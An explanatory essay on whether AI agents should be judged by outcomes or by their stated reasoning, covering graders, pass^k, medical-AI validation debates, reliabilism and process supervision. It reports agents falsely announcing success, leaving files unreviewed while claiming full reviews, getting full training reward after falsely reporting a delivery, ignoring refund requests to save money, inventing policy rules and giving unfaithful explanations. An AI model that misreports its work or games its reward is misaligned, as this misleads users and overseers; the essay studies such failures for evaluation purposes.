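# Judging AI agents by their outcomes or by their stated reasoning

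## What an agent produces that can be judged

An AI agent is a language model with access to tools. It can search a database, send a message, run a program or make a payment, and it works step by step until it stops or somebody stops it. Along the way it writes about what it is doing and why. Someone deciding whether to trust an agent can look at the results of its actions, the reasons it gives for them or the log of what it did, and people disagree about which should matter most.

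Suppose a customer asks an airline's customer-service agent for a seat on a morning flight. The agent replies, "Your flight has been booked," but the airline's database contains no reservation. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a testing guide from Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, uses this case to define "outcome" as the state of the world, or of the test environment, when the agent has finished. Here the outcome is whether the reservation exists, regardless of what the agent said.

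Agents often claim success when they have failed. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, examined 9,876 runs of customer-service agents in a simulated business. In 45% of the failed airline runs and 48% of the failed retail runs, the agent announced a success that the database did not show. *RUIBench* (2026), a test of coding agents that operate robots, reports that 82.1% of Claude Code's failed episodes and 70.9% of Codex's ended in a claim of completion. An agent can also act on such a claim. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes an AI travel agent that never verified a booking confirmation, told the user that the booking was complete, and created two real calendar events from the supposed reservation.

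Besides the closing message and the database, a judge can examine the recorded actions, which are the log of tool calls, their inputs and the replies. This log is useful because the system keeps it, not the agent. In the airline case, it would show whether the agent called the booking tool and whether the tool returned an error. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked twelve models to review sets of files, then compared each final report with the log. In 67.9% of runs, the agent left at least one file unopened, even though a single distinctive line from a file was enough to count it as opened. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, the report either claimed a full review or didn't mention the unopened files.

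An agent's stated reasoning is the text in which it gives its reasons. It may write this before acting (a chain of thought) or afterwards (an explanation). *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model can store intermediate results in its own text and build on them, so a chain of thought can help produce the action that follows. An explanation written after the agent has made a payment cannot have caused that payment. Stated reasoning, recorded actions and messages together make up the transcript, the complete record of one run.

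An agent also produces the computation inside its model, which nobody reads directly. A language model converts words into long lists of numbers, called activations, and converts those back into words. Researchers can now translate a little of this. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a tool that translates an activation into a passage of English, though the passages sometimes contain invented details and take too much computing to produce for every word of a long transcript. The method in Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) identifies words that the model is disposed to use but has not written, but the patterns it reads account for less than a tenth of the model's internal activity. For a shop that has to decide this afternoon whether to approve a refund, the agent's stated reasoning is still the nearest available substitute for the computation.

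### Sound, plausible and faithful reasoning

Reasoning is sound when its premises are true and its steps support the conclusion. It is plausible when a reader finds it convincing, whether or not it is sound. It is faithful when it reports what actually produced the action. The distinction between plausibility and faithfulness predates today's agents. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) complained that researchers kept conflating the two. They worried about a judge who reads a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, finds the accompanying explanation convincing, and assumes that it reflects how the model reached its prediction. They also argued that people cannot assess faithfulness by reading an explanation, since anyone who already understood the model would not need one.

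An explanation can be sound and plausible without being faithful to how the model got its answer. In Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), researchers asked a Claude model to add 36 and 59 and then explain how it got 95. The model described the method children learn at school, carrying the 1, but the researchers found that one pathway inside it estimated the rough size of the answer while another worked out the last digit. When they asked for the cosine of a large number, the model sometimes claimed to have done a calculation that they could find no trace of. If the answer is also wrong, such an explanation is plausible but neither sound nor faithful.

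An explanation can also be faithful without being sound or persuasive. Suppose an agent writes "the customer's surname begins with M, so I refuse the refund", and the surname did decide the outcome. The report is accurate, but the reasoning is unsound and unlikely to convince anyone. It is rarer for an explanation to be only sound, as when a model memorises an answer and attaches a correct proof in notation that the reader cannot follow.

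Of these properties, plausibility is the default. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) attributes this to training on vast amounts of human writing, which rewards answers that sound like a person's. This training does not reward the model for accurately reporting its own workings.

Researchers disagree about whether soundness is part of faithfulness. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, include soundness among their four criteria for a faithful explanation, but concede that it can't be a strict requirement because a model can itself reason badly. Nwadike and colleagues separate soundness from faithfulness, which seems better because an explanation can accurately report a bad argument. To judge soundness, they prefer mechanical checks where these exist, such as redoing the arithmetic or replaying the agent's tool calls, to asking whether the text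 seems convincing.

### The refund agent

Suppose a shop lets an agent decide refunds. Under the shop's policy, any customer who asks within 30 days of delivery gets a refund, and the agent must take the delivery date from the order record. The outcome is right if it follows the 30-day rule, counting from the day the parcel actually arrived.

| | Sound reasoning | Unsound reasoning |
|---|---|---|
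| **Right outcome** | The parcel arrived 12 days ago and the record shows this. The agent applies the 30-day rule and pays. | The parcel arrived 12 days ago. The agent cites a "loyal customer" rule that does not exist, and pays. |
| **Wrong outcome** | The parcel arrived 12 days ago, but the courier entered a false date and the record shows 42. The agent applies the rule and refuses. | The parcel arrived 90 days ago. The agent cites the same non-existent rule, and pays. |

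When an agent relies on a false database entry, whether its reasoning is sound depends on how it words its premise. If it reasons from "The parcel arrived 42 days ago", the premise is false and the argument is unsound, even if every step follows. But if its premise is "The record shows 42 days, and the policy is to go by the record", that is true, and the agent has made no mistake. Retraining it wouldn't help, because the error is in the courier's entry. Someone reading the reasoning would see nothing wrong, and would have to look at the outcome, most likely through an angry customer's complaint, to discover that the shop had broken its promise.

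The refund under the invented rule is the opposite case. The customer gets what the shop owes, the database is correct, and nobody complains. Only someone who compares the agent's reasons with the written policy will notice a problem. If the agent later applies the same rule to a parcel that arrived 90 days ago, the shop loses money.

Soundness also depends on what the agent is trying to decide. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* describes a simulated vending business, run by the testing company Andon Labs, in which Claude Opus 5 reasoned that ignoring refund emails would save money because there was no clear penalty. That reasoning may be sound if the goal is profit, although a rival model, GPT-5.6 Sol, paid out far more in refunds and still won. But it can't settle whether the customer should get a refund, because it omits the only premise that matters,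 which is what the business owes. The refund agent's reasoning can therefore be called sound only if its premises include the shop's policy.

### Graders and repeated attempts

A grader is any procedure that scores a run: code, a model or a person. The simplest kind for an agent is a state check, which inspects the final state directly. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, built a widely used test of customer-service agents around one. They wrote each task so that the policy and the customer's wishes allow only one correct final database, and they scored each run as

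$$r = r_{\text{action}} \times r_{\text{output}}$$

where both factors are 0 or 1. The first is 1 if the final database matches the target exactly, and the second is 1 if the agent's replies contain the information that the customer needed. Failing either gives zero. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) values this design for removing subjective judgement from the score.

A run that reaches the required outcome while breaking a rule that applied to it is called a corrupt success. Yao and colleagues concede that an agent could pass their test even if it broke the policy by issuing a return without first getting the customer's confirmation.

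Qualities such as the clarity of a reply are hard to check with code, so testers also use a model judge, a language model that serves as a grader. The sample refund test in Anthropic's guide combines several graders. A state check confirms that the ticket is resolved and the refund processed. Another check searches the log for an identity check, a refund of no more than $100 and a confirmation message. A model judge then assesses, among other things, whether the agent's response is based on the policy it looked up. That last check ought to catch the invented loyalty rule.

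Judges differ in whether they catch a failed run. A false positive is a failed run that a grader accepts as a success, and the false positive rate is the share of failed runs it accepts. Advani found that model judges from 2024 and 2025 tended to treat confident closing language as evidence that the agent had done the job. When allowed to flag a tenth of all runs for human review, the strongest judge caught 13% of the false successes, compared with about 10% for random selection.

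A single run is little evidence of an agent's reliability, even with a perfect grader, because the same agent can succeed at a task on one attempt and fail on the next. The measure pass^k is the probability that an agent succeeds in all of k independent attempts at a task. An agent with a 75% chance of success per attempt has about a 42% chance (0.75³) of succeeding three times in a row. The related measure pass@k is the probability of at least one success in k attempts, which is about 98% for the same agent over three attempts. A programmer who can throw away bad drafts may care about pass@k, but a shop needs pass^k because every customer expects the right refund.

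To estimate it, Yao and colleagues run each task n times, count the c successes, and work out what fraction of all possible selections of k attempts contains only successes:

$$\text{pass}^k = \mathbb{E}_{\text{task}}\left[\binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}\right]$$

τ-bench measures an agent's reliability by the chance that it succeeds on every one of several attempts at a task, averaged over tasks. For three attempts, this measure is called pass^3. It is about 42% for an agent with a 75% chance of success on every task. An agent that always succeeds on half its tasks and succeeds half the time on the rest also averages 75%, but its pass^3 is about 56%. In the 2024 τ-bench tests, GPT-4o's success rate on retail tasks was about 61% for a single attempt and about 25% for eight out of eight. If every task had carried the same 61% chance, the second figure would have been about 2%. The model must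 therefore have been dependable on some tasks and poor on others, which is useful to know before deciding what to hand over to it. However, if the check looks only at the final state, an agent that issues three correct refunds by following a rule it made up is still credited with three successes.

### What the verdict is for

People can use judgments of an agent to decide whether to release it, to check individual runs after deployment, or to train it. These uses require different things from the grader.

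State checks work best before release, when testers control the environment. Testers know the correct final state because they wrote it down, they can run the same refund request fifty times, and mistakes don't harm customers.

Nobody has written down the right answers for the cases a deployed agent handles, and Anthropic's guide lists this lack of ground truth among the drawbacks of monitoring live systems. A state check can confirm that a refund went out but not that the shop owed it, and by then the money has gone. A reviewer can read the agent's stated reasons and its log up to that point while there is still time to hold the payment. The value of that review depends on monitorability, which is how well a reader of the stated reasoning can predict or detect a given property of the agent's behaviour, such as a readiness to make up policy.

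In training, the verdict serves as a reward, and the model becomes more likely to do whatever earns it. Developers can reward the final result (outcome supervision) or the quality of each step (process supervision). Both methods risk reward hacking, where a model scores well on the measure without doing what its designers wanted. *EnvOpt* (2026) gives an example of what an outcome reward can miss. In two training runs, an agent tried to deliver audio clips by a route it did not yet have permission to use, and the tool rejected the attempt. In one run the agent's reply acknowledged the failure, and in the other it claimed the delivery had gone through. Both runs received full reward because the grader checked only the final state, not the log.

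Someone can therefore take different positions for different uses without contradiction. A retailer might release its refund agent based on state checks over several hundred test cases, but hold any live refund whose log contains no policy lookup. The same retailer might refuse to reward well-argued explanations in training because it fears this would teach the agent to argue well for improper refunds.

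## The case for judging agents by their outcomes

On this view, a shop should trust its refund agent if it pays the refunds the shop owes and refuses the rest, over enough cases to rule out luck. The agent's stated reasoning may help an engineer find a fault, but it doesn't count for or against the agent. The shop knows what a correct refund is, but a convincing explanation may not describe how the agent actually reached its decision. Many managers already judge their staff by results. Ethan Mollick, who studies AI in business, argues that organisations can do the same with agents, without first mapping how the organisation's work gets done.

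### Results and routes

Anthropic's testing guide, published in January 2026, advises that it is often better to "grade what the agent produced, not the path it took". Agents regularly find valid routes that a test's designers did not foresee, and a test that requires particular steps in a particular order fails them for it. Testers are often tempted to write such tests, which Anthropic advises against. For a refund, they might require the agent to read the policy, open the order record, verify the customer's identity and then pay. An agent that verified the customer before reading the policy would fail, even though it did nothing wrong.

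The guide also describes a flight-booking problem that Claude Opus 4.5 attempted in τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. The model used a loophole in the airline's policy to find a better solution for the customer than the test allowed for, so it failed. This is weaker evidence against checking steps than it may seem, because the fault may have been too narrow a definition of the right outcome. A state check like the original τ-bench's accepts only one final state. Whether the outcome was good also depends on who is judging it, since an airline might reasonably count an exploited loophole as a failure.

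The same guide tells teams to read transcripts. Anthropic does not take a score at face value until someone has read some of the runs behind it, because a transcript can show whether the agent made a real mistake or the grader rejected a valid solution. This is compatible with judging by outcomes, but because graders are sometimes wrong, a score is weak evidence until someone has checked the grader.

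### How outcome graders work

Coding agents are usually graded with software tests. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark, gives the agent a real bug report from a popular Python project and the code from before the maintainers fixed the bug. The benchmark then runs two sets of the project's tests on the agent's version. Tests in the first set failed on the old code and passed after the maintainers' fix, so they check whether the bug is gone. Tests in the second set passed both before and after the fix, so they check whether the agent broke anything else. The agent succeeds only if every test in both sets passes.

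Anthropic illustrates outcome-based grading with the task of fixing a login page that lets people in when they leave the password empty. The tests submit an empty password and then no password at all, and the system must reject both. A state check then looks for a record of the blocked attempt in the security log. The agent can rewrite the login code in any way that passes these checks. Mathematicians can judge AI in much the same way when a computer checks the finished proof, however the model found it.

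A state check on the refund agent would start from a fresh copy of the shop's database, containing an order delivered 12 days ago. A simulated customer asks for a refund. When the conversation ends, a short program checks that the database contains one refund for the right amount on the right order, with no unwanted changes elsewhere. The tester then resets the database, since leftovers from one attempt can distort the next. WebArena, a test of agents that use websites, includes a similar check that searches the site's own records for an order, because a confirmation page can appear even when no order exists. OSWorld, which gives agents control of a whole computer, uses scripts that inspect files, application settings and databases after the run.

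The choice of test cases matters as much as the check. An agent that pays everybody would get full marks on a test of only valid claims, so the tester has to include customers whom the agent should refuse. Anthropic learned this when building tests for Claude's web search, where it was hard to prevent needless searches without losing useful ones. Anthropic also recommends partial credit. A support agent that identifies the problem and verifies the customer but fails to issue the refund is better than one that fails immediately, though τ-bench would give both zero. Awarding partial credit means checking some of the intermediate steps, so even a tester who cares mainly about results may end up grading part of the process.

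When nobody knows the right answer in advance, the judge has to wait for the results. A retailer could record every refund decision and compare it two months later with complaints, bank disputes and corrected delivery records. That comparison could expose the courier's false date, which a state check would miss if the test database contained the same error.

A retailer can also assign customers at random to the old agent or a new one and compare the results, a method called A/B testing. The two groups should be alike on average, so a difference too large to be chance is good evidence that one agent does better. Anthropic warns that such a comparison takes days or weeks, needs enough customers and reveals little about why the results differ. But nobody has to understand how either agent works to run the test, and medicine relies on randomised trials for the same reason.

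### The argument from medicine

Doctors prescribed aspirin as a painkiller for nearly a century before anyone understood how it worked. In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London argued that they should be willing to use AI on similar terms. *The Allure of Simplicity* (Grote, 2023) summarises his argument: medicine and deep learning both produce powerful tools while knowledge of the underlying causes lags behind, so explanations of why the tools work are often misleading. London proposes holding AI to the same standards as other treatments, preferably through randomised trials, and accepting opaque systems that pass.

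Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, made the same comparison using acetaminophen (paracetamol). Scientists still have competing accounts of how it works, but numerous randomised trials have shown it to be safe and effective. In a passage that Mayo quotes in *The AI/ML Wars*, they call for testing medical AI thoroughly on as many different populations as possible, instead of requiring it to explain each decision. Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, quotes their further condition that the tests should show better results for patients and no disproportionate harm to marginalised groups, which is a much stricter standard than a high benchmark score.

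Part of the argument is that a convincing theory can do harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much breast tissue as possible would make cancer less likely to return. It took a series of clinical trials to show that they were wrong.

Carriero, de Hond and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI in Healthcare*, show how something similar could happen with AI. They simulated hospital patients, trained a model on 20,000 of them to predict kidney disease, and tested it on another 100,000. It predicted well, ranking a patient with the disease above one without it about 80% of the time. They then used a standard method to find which facts about a patient influenced the model. Older patients got lower risk scores, although age raises the risk in the simulation. The strongest predictor was an insulin prescription, which has no effect on the kidneys in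 the simulation.

Both results came from the data and were not defects in the predictions. The sample contained only hospital patients, and the younger ones were more likely to have kidney disease. Insulin use indicated diabetes, which the researchers had left out of the data. A doctor who judged the model by whether its reasons made medical sense might have discarded a good predictor, but it would have been much worse to take those reasons as advice and stop prescribing insulin.

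The explanations in this debate are mostly heat maps and lists of influential factors, which a separate method produces afterward. An agent's stated reasoning may be a better or worse guide than these. That uncertainty affects the case for ignoring an agent's reasons, but not the case for trials.

### Reliabilism

The medical argument has a basis in reliabilism, a theory of knowledge which holds that a belief is justified if the method that produced it is reliable, meaning that most of the beliefs it produces are true. Alvin Goldman set out the theory in 1979, and Beddor (2026), in *Reliabilism and its Rivals*, still counts it among the leading accounts of justification. The method need not be perfect, but it must be right much more than half the time (*Reliabilist Epistemology*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2008). Someone with good eyesight can be justified in believing there is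 a cat on the wall without being able to explain how vision works.

In 2018, Juan Durán and Nico Formanek extended the theory to computers as computational reliabilism, which holds that a person is justified in believing a result if a reliable computer process produced it. *Beyond transparency* (2025) lists the kinds of evidence that can show a process is reliable, including formal methods, performance measures and the expertise of the people involved. None of this evidence requires looking inside the algorithm. Grote places London nearer to judging by outcomes alone, and Durán nearer to judging the whole process of building and checking a system. A shop that followed Durán would want to know how the refund agent's developers had tested it, as well as how many refunds it got right.

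Reliabilism supports judging an agent by a long run of varied outcomes. It gives little weight to a single success, which could be a lucky guess. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Arthur, who has good grounds for a belief but holds it out of wishful thinking. His belief is unjustified even if it is true. The refund agent that pays a valid claim under an invented "loyal customer" rule is in much the same position. A reliabilist would judge that rule by how often it leads to the right refund, which is only as often as loyal customers happen to be within the 30-day refund period.

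In 1980, Laurence BonJour objected to reliabilism with the case of Norman, who has a perfectly reliable power of clairvoyance but no evidence that he has it. Through this power, Norman comes to believe that the President is in New York. The belief comes from a reliable source, yet it seems wrong to call it justified, because Norman has no reason to trust it. The case is a problem for reliabilism as a general theory, but less of a problem for the shop. The manager has test results, which Norman lacks, and can rely on them even if the agent has no information about its own reliability.

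A more practical difficulty is the generality problem, described in Conee and Feldman's *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*. Any belief comes from many types of process at once, and these can differ in reliability. Seeing a computer on a desk, for example, is an instance of visual perception, of visual perception in good conditions, and of visual perception at that place and time. A refund can similarly be classed as the output of a certain model, of that model with the shop's instructions, or of that model handling a damaged-goods claim in Polish. If the agent is right 99% of the time overall but 80% of the time on Polish damage claims, the shop has to decide which figure applies. Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, finds the same difficulty in comparing doctors with AI. The comparison can give different results for the whole population, a local community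 or patients with a particular disease, and there may be no obvious reason to prefer one level.

### The reply that validation is not enough

Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2022), in *Why we do need Explainable AI for Healthcare*, accept that medical AI needs rigorous testing, but argue that testing alone cannot prevent a loss of control. They fear that clinicians will merely carry out what a proven system recommends, and that the technology will spread too quickly for anyone to oversee it. They also reject the comparison between medical AI and drugs, and point instead to radiography machines, which only specialists may operate. Those specialists must know something about how the machine works because it can fail in ways that they need to control. Explanations could also save money by helping developers discard implausible models before an expensive trial.

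The journal version, *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (2025), is more cautious. Cinà and colleagues called explainable AI "our main tool against loss of control" in 2022, but only "a useful tool" in 2025. They had also asserted that explanation techniques already led developers to discard the vast majority of models before testing, but in the later version they say only that models may be discarded this way. They kept their central claim that testing alone cannot prevent a loss of control.

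That claim seems right for agents. A refund agent could pass every test and still leave the shop with no way to stop a bad payment. But explanations wouldn't necessarily provide that control. A spending limit, or a rule that a person must approve refunds over $100, would constrain the agent even if nobody read its reasons. The kidney simulation also suggests that discarding models because they seem implausible will sometimes remove good ones.

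Holm makes a narrower objection. Testing may justify a doctor in believing that an AI's recommendation is accurate, but doctors and patients are supposed to make many decisions together. Suppose a well-tested system ranks removing both breasts as the best treatment for a woman with cancer. She can't easily weigh that against what matters to her without knowing why the system ranks it above the alternatives. A customer who gets a refund doesn't need to know the agent's reasons, though one the agent refuses might.

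Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring continued the exchange in 2026 with *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI*. They grant that after-the-fact explanations only approximate what a model did, but argue that such explanations can still be useful. They cite an experiment in which radiologists working with an AI were 4.7 percentage points more accurate at identifying lung lesions when they also saw heat maps. Experts who saw the heat maps were more likely to follow the AI when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong. Hatherley and colleagues acknowledge that in some other studies, explanations made the combined performance of humans and AI worse.

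This defence of explanations relies on better diagnoses, which are outcomes. The 2026 editorial *Explainable artificial intelligence for trustworthy and human-centric healthcare* proposes a suitable test, which compares how people perform with and without explanations while keeping the AI's predictions the same. Someone who judges agents by outcomes can accept both the defence and the test. If reading the refund agent's reasons leads a reviewer to stop more bad payments than good ones, the shop should have someone read those reasons.

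### Whether the comparison with drugs holds for agents

Few medical AI systems have earned trust the way paracetamol did. The blog post *AI in Medicine* (2025) cites a review that found only 86 randomised trials in the field, more than two-thirds of them too small or questionable in method. Genin and Grote, in *Randomised Controlled Trials in Medical AI*, write that most studies use old data outside the clinic and measure substitutes for what matters to patients. For now, the comparison with drugs mainly describes how people should test AI.

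Trial results also carry over to new settings less well for AI than for drugs. As Grote notes, researchers often expect a drug's average effect to hold outside the trial if the trial included the relevant groups of patients. An AI system can fail in another hospital in the same city. One system for detecting diabetic eye disease had outperformed specialists during training, but poor lighting at a hospital in Thailand produced many images it could not grade. An agent depends on even more of its surroundings. If a courier added a new delivery status or a supplier redesigned its website, the agent would be working in conditions its tests had not covered.

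A drug should also stay the same after its trial, but *VITAL* (2026), a framework for testing agents in drug development, warns that an agent's behaviour may change with an update to its model, instructions, tools or sources of information. Hatherley describes a doctor who enters the same symptoms before and after an update, gets two different diagnoses and can't assume that the newer one is right. Updates can also disrupt what people have learned about when to rely on a system, so that people and AI perform worse together until the people adjust. According to *Advancing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare Through Meta-Research* (2026), such changes limit the comparison with drugs but don't make it impossible to measure the effects of AI.

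Agents are much easier to retest than drugs are in clinical trials. A shop might repeat several hundred simulated refunds in an afternoon. Anthropic recommends keeping tasks that an agent already performs reliably as a regression suite, a set of tests that it should pass nearly every time, and running the suite after each change. Frequent updates are therefore manageable for software tests and state checks. They are a more serious problem for comparisons with later results, since two months of bank disputes may describe a model that the shop has already replaced.

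Rare failures are harder to deal with. Suppose an agent handles 300 test refunds without a mistake. If its true error rate were 1%, the chance of such a clean run would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. More generally, after n successes and no failures, the highest error rate p that the test leaves reasonably open, at 95% confidence, is given by

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

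After 300 clean runs, the error rate could therefore still be about 1%, or 100 wrong decisions in 10,000. Ruling out a rate above one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 clean runs. The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent and that the test cases resemble the real ones, which is hard to ensure when customers can ask for anything.

*VITAL* concludes that testing every possibility is generally infeasible, and recommends choosing test cases by risk, including ordinary requests, borderline ones, foreseeable misuse and rare failures with serious consequences. It also recommends evaluating the complete workflow, because later steps can build on an early error and produce a coherent but wrong result.

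Aircraft may be a better comparison than drugs. According to *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026), people trust an aircraft because it flies repeatedly, within tolerances and in different weather. That trust applies only within limits, just as a drug is approved only for a particular condition. A comparable record for an agent would specify its version, instructions, tools and type of task. The refund agent can have such a record because it does one job whose results the shop can check. But an office assistant that books flights one day may have to renegotiate a lease the next, and its success with flights is little evidence about leases. Its manager has to decide whether to let it proceed before there is any outcome to judge, and may have little to go on except its plan and stated reasons.

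## The case for judging agents by their reasoning

People who would judge agents by their reasoning think that the results of many important decisions come too late to help, and that a sound argument is often the best ground for trust when someone has to decide. If an agent negotiates a ten-year lease, for example, the company will probably have replaced the agent several times before anyone knows whether the terms were good. But a manager can check the rents that the agent quotes today and ask whether they support the offer.

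### Ought's argument

Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun set out this view in April 2022 on the website of Ought, the machine-learning lab where they were building a research assistant called Elicit. They argue for process supervision over outcome supervision, and want developers to divide each task into steps people can understand. They are writing about how to build AI, but their reasons also apply to deciding when to trust it.

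People already trust some conclusions because of the reasoning behind them. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and the plan for deploying it, not because they had watched similar telescopes succeed. Archaeologists date the oldest stone tools using minerals in the surrounding sediment that preserve a record of the Earth's magnetic field, although no witness can confirm the date.

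Outcome data is expensive or impossible for AI developers to collect on tasks such as making long-range forecasts, advising on government policy or predicting the long-term effects of a vaccine. It is much easier to collect on tasks such as keeping people watching videos or persuading them in a short conversation. Ought worries that if developers know only how to train on outcomes, AI will become good at persuasion sooner than at planning.

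Even when outcomes are available, developers usually measure success by a substitute for what people want. Nobody can fully write down an objective such as avoiding every side effect that people would dislike if they understood it, so developers use measures that can't always distinguish what is good from what only seems good. Stuhlmüller and Byun expect a sufficiently capable system to exploit the difference, by tampering with sensors or corrupting institutions if that is the easiest way to get a high score. The agent that received full reward in training after falsely reporting a delivery is a minor example of what such measures can miss.

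The essay illustrates the choice with an AI that advises a business on trades, product launches and hiring. The company could train it on business returns, so that it learns to recommend whatever looks good in hindsight. Or it could train the adviser to recommend what looks good in foresight to a human supervisor, who examines each proposal with the help of AI tools. Suppose a product launch succeeds only because a rival's factory burned down. Training on returns would reward the adviser for recommending the launch, even though the fire caused its success. A supervisor reviewing the proposal beforehand would ask what evidence of demand there was, and might reject it. The essay also describes a compromise, in which a program that predicts long-term results chooses among proposals that look equally good in advance.

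A supervisor who relies on foresight may reject a good idea that seems strange. Ought also concedes that developers can almost always improve a system's score on any one measure by training the whole system on it. In image recognition and language processing, systems trained this way had already replaced those built from separate, understandable parts. The case for judging agents by their reasoning is therefore strongest where there is no measure to train on or the available measure is a poor guide to what people want. Elicit's developers say they build it with process supervision because correct reasoning is especially important in high-impact situations.

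### Irreversible acts, appeals and luck

Reading an agent's reasons can also prevent irreversible harm. *Thoughts on "Process-Based Supervision"* (Steven Byrnes, 2023) describes a version of the idea from Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. The AI thinks without access to the live internet or to people. Before it takes an outside action, such as sending an email, it must write out the proposed step. For a small fraction of these proposals, a person pauses the system and judges the step before the AI carries it out.

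Karnofsky aims to train the AI on that judgment alone, so that it is never rewarded for the results of a harmful action. A shop could use the same kind of pause as a safeguard by having someone read the agent's reasons for every large refund before the refund is paid.

Byrnes was at first reluctant to call this supervising a process, because each written step is the outcome of thinking nobody sees. Under Karnofsky's rules, the AI could think privately for five hours before proposing its email. The stated reasons may not match that hidden thinking, but the reviewer doesn't always need them to. For example, a proposal to wire $5,000 to an account that isn't in the company's records is bad regardless of how the agent arrived at it.

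Some of an agent's errors are hard to detect without checking its reasoning. *Process Evaluation for Agentic Systems* (Gritta, Paul and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical healthcare assistant that recommends a plausible treatment but invents the rationale. If the treatment is unsafe, a doctor who looks only at the recommendation may not find out until it harms a patient. Checking the rationale gives the doctor a chance to find the error before then.

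Reasons also give the people affected by a decision something to dispute. A customer who is told that a shop's agent decides 98% of refund requests correctly can't use that figure to show that hers is among the other 2%. But if the shop tells her that the agent refused because the parcel arrived 42 days ago, she can show a dated photo of the courier delivering it 12 days ago. Groth, Cochez and colleagues (2026) likewise argue in *Explanation as Evaluation* that explanations let users understand, check and, if necessary, challenge an AI system's output.

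One example is a system that predicts whether a legal appeal will succeed. Its explanation can help the judge find the legal basis for a ruling, though it doesn't justify the ruling itself. Some laws already entitle people to an explanation of certain automated decisions. But an explanation is useful for an appeal only if the decision-maker is willing to change the decision when the stated reason turns out to be false.

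A single good result may also be luck. Gritta and colleagues point out that an agent can reach a correct conclusion through flawed reasoning, or through errors that cancel out. The refund agent might misread both the delivery date and the length of the refund period, yet still pay a valid claim. Repeated tests would probably expose those mistakes, but a company can't repeat some decisions, such as signing a lease, hundreds of times to see how often they succeed.

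### How people score reasoning

Judges often score reasoning with a rubric, which lists the qualities to look for. In *Do Web Agents Investigate Before They Decide?*, Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) asked two experts to award up to one point for each of three qualities. Factual correctness means the facts the agent cites exist in the material. Logical coherence means the decision follows from those facts. Completeness means the reasoning covers all the key policy considerations.

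Factual correctness and logical coherence together come close to soundness. Completeness also matters because a sound argument can still leave out something important. A refund agent might correctly work out that a parcel arrived within the last 30 days but never mention that the shop already refunded the order last week.

Groth and colleagues offer a longer list, which separates logical qualities, such as validity and consistency, from rhetorical ones, such as clarity and persuasiveness. They propose choosing the relevant qualities while designing a system, having it explain each output, and then scoring the explanations. Testers don't need to know the correct outputs, so they could use this method for scientific questions that nobody has answered yet.

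Groth and colleagues define a system's performance as the combined quality of its explanations. By that definition, a system could perform well by arguing carefully for the wrong answer every time. The quality of explanations can stand in for performance only if good explanations tend to accompany correct answers, which researchers have to test.

A stricter method compares the agent's reasoning with a reference argument. For each test case, Sakib and colleagues wrote down the right decision, a valid justification and the facts needed to support it. They gave these and the agent's reasoning to a model judge, DeepSeek-V3.2, which scored the reasoning from 0 to 1. Full marks required the correct issue, specific evidence and sound logic. Reasoning that went in the right direction but lacked key details earned 0.4 to 0.6, and vague or mostly wrong reasoning earned 0.1 to 0.3. The agent could give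 its reasons in its own words.

A judge can use a reference argument only if somebody has already solved the case. Nobody can supply the correct answer in advance for the forecasts and policy questions that concern Ought, so a judge has to rely on a rubric or check the steps one at a time.

Ought's example of a task with checkable steps is deciding whether to take iron supplements. A researcher clarifies what benefit the person hopes for, then searches for studies. For each study, they ask whether the participants were similar to that person, whether it was a randomised trial and whether its risk of bias is acceptable. Someone else can check these answers against the study without knowing whether iron will help. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* applies the same principle to training, with feedback on every step of a mathematical solution.

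Gritta and colleagues turn the steps into a checklist of yes-or-no questions, which a model judge answers after reading the whole transcript. In one task, the agent has to add up the points that drivers over 28 scored in the Formula One race after the one in which Kimi Räikkönen told his team to leave him alone. The twelve questions for this task cover both what the agent stated, such as whether it named the right race and the right five drivers, and what it did, such as whether it used a code tool to calculate the total.

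GPT-4.1 found the correct total, 46, but scored 84 out of 100 on the checklist because it did the sum without the calculator. GPT-4.1-mini scored 97 and got the total wrong, because it made a mistake identifying the drivers. The designers had given some questions more weight than others, so an agent lost 3 points for a factual mistake that ruined the answer and 16 for skipping the calculator. This checklist was therefore a better measure of whether an agent followed the recommended procedure than of whether its reasoning was sound.

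Testers can also make premises easier to check by requiring references. *RiskChainBench* (2026) tests agents that investigate websites for signs of risk. After browsing, the agent must give a conclusion, a rationale and references to its evidence. Only observations recorded during the run count as evidence, so an agent can't support its case with a page it never opened.

### When the decision and the reasoning disagree

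Sakib and colleagues scored decisions and reasoning separately, which shows how far the two diverge. They wrote 750 cases: 300 disputed edits to Wikipedia, 300 refund and fraud cases in an online shop, and 150 moderation cases on a Reddit-style forum. The information the agent sees first often points to the wrong decision. The decisive evidence is elsewhere, perhaps in an order history or an internal note. In one shop case, the agent starts with only a customer's request for a $176.10 refund for an order he says never arrived, and it has to work out what to look up.

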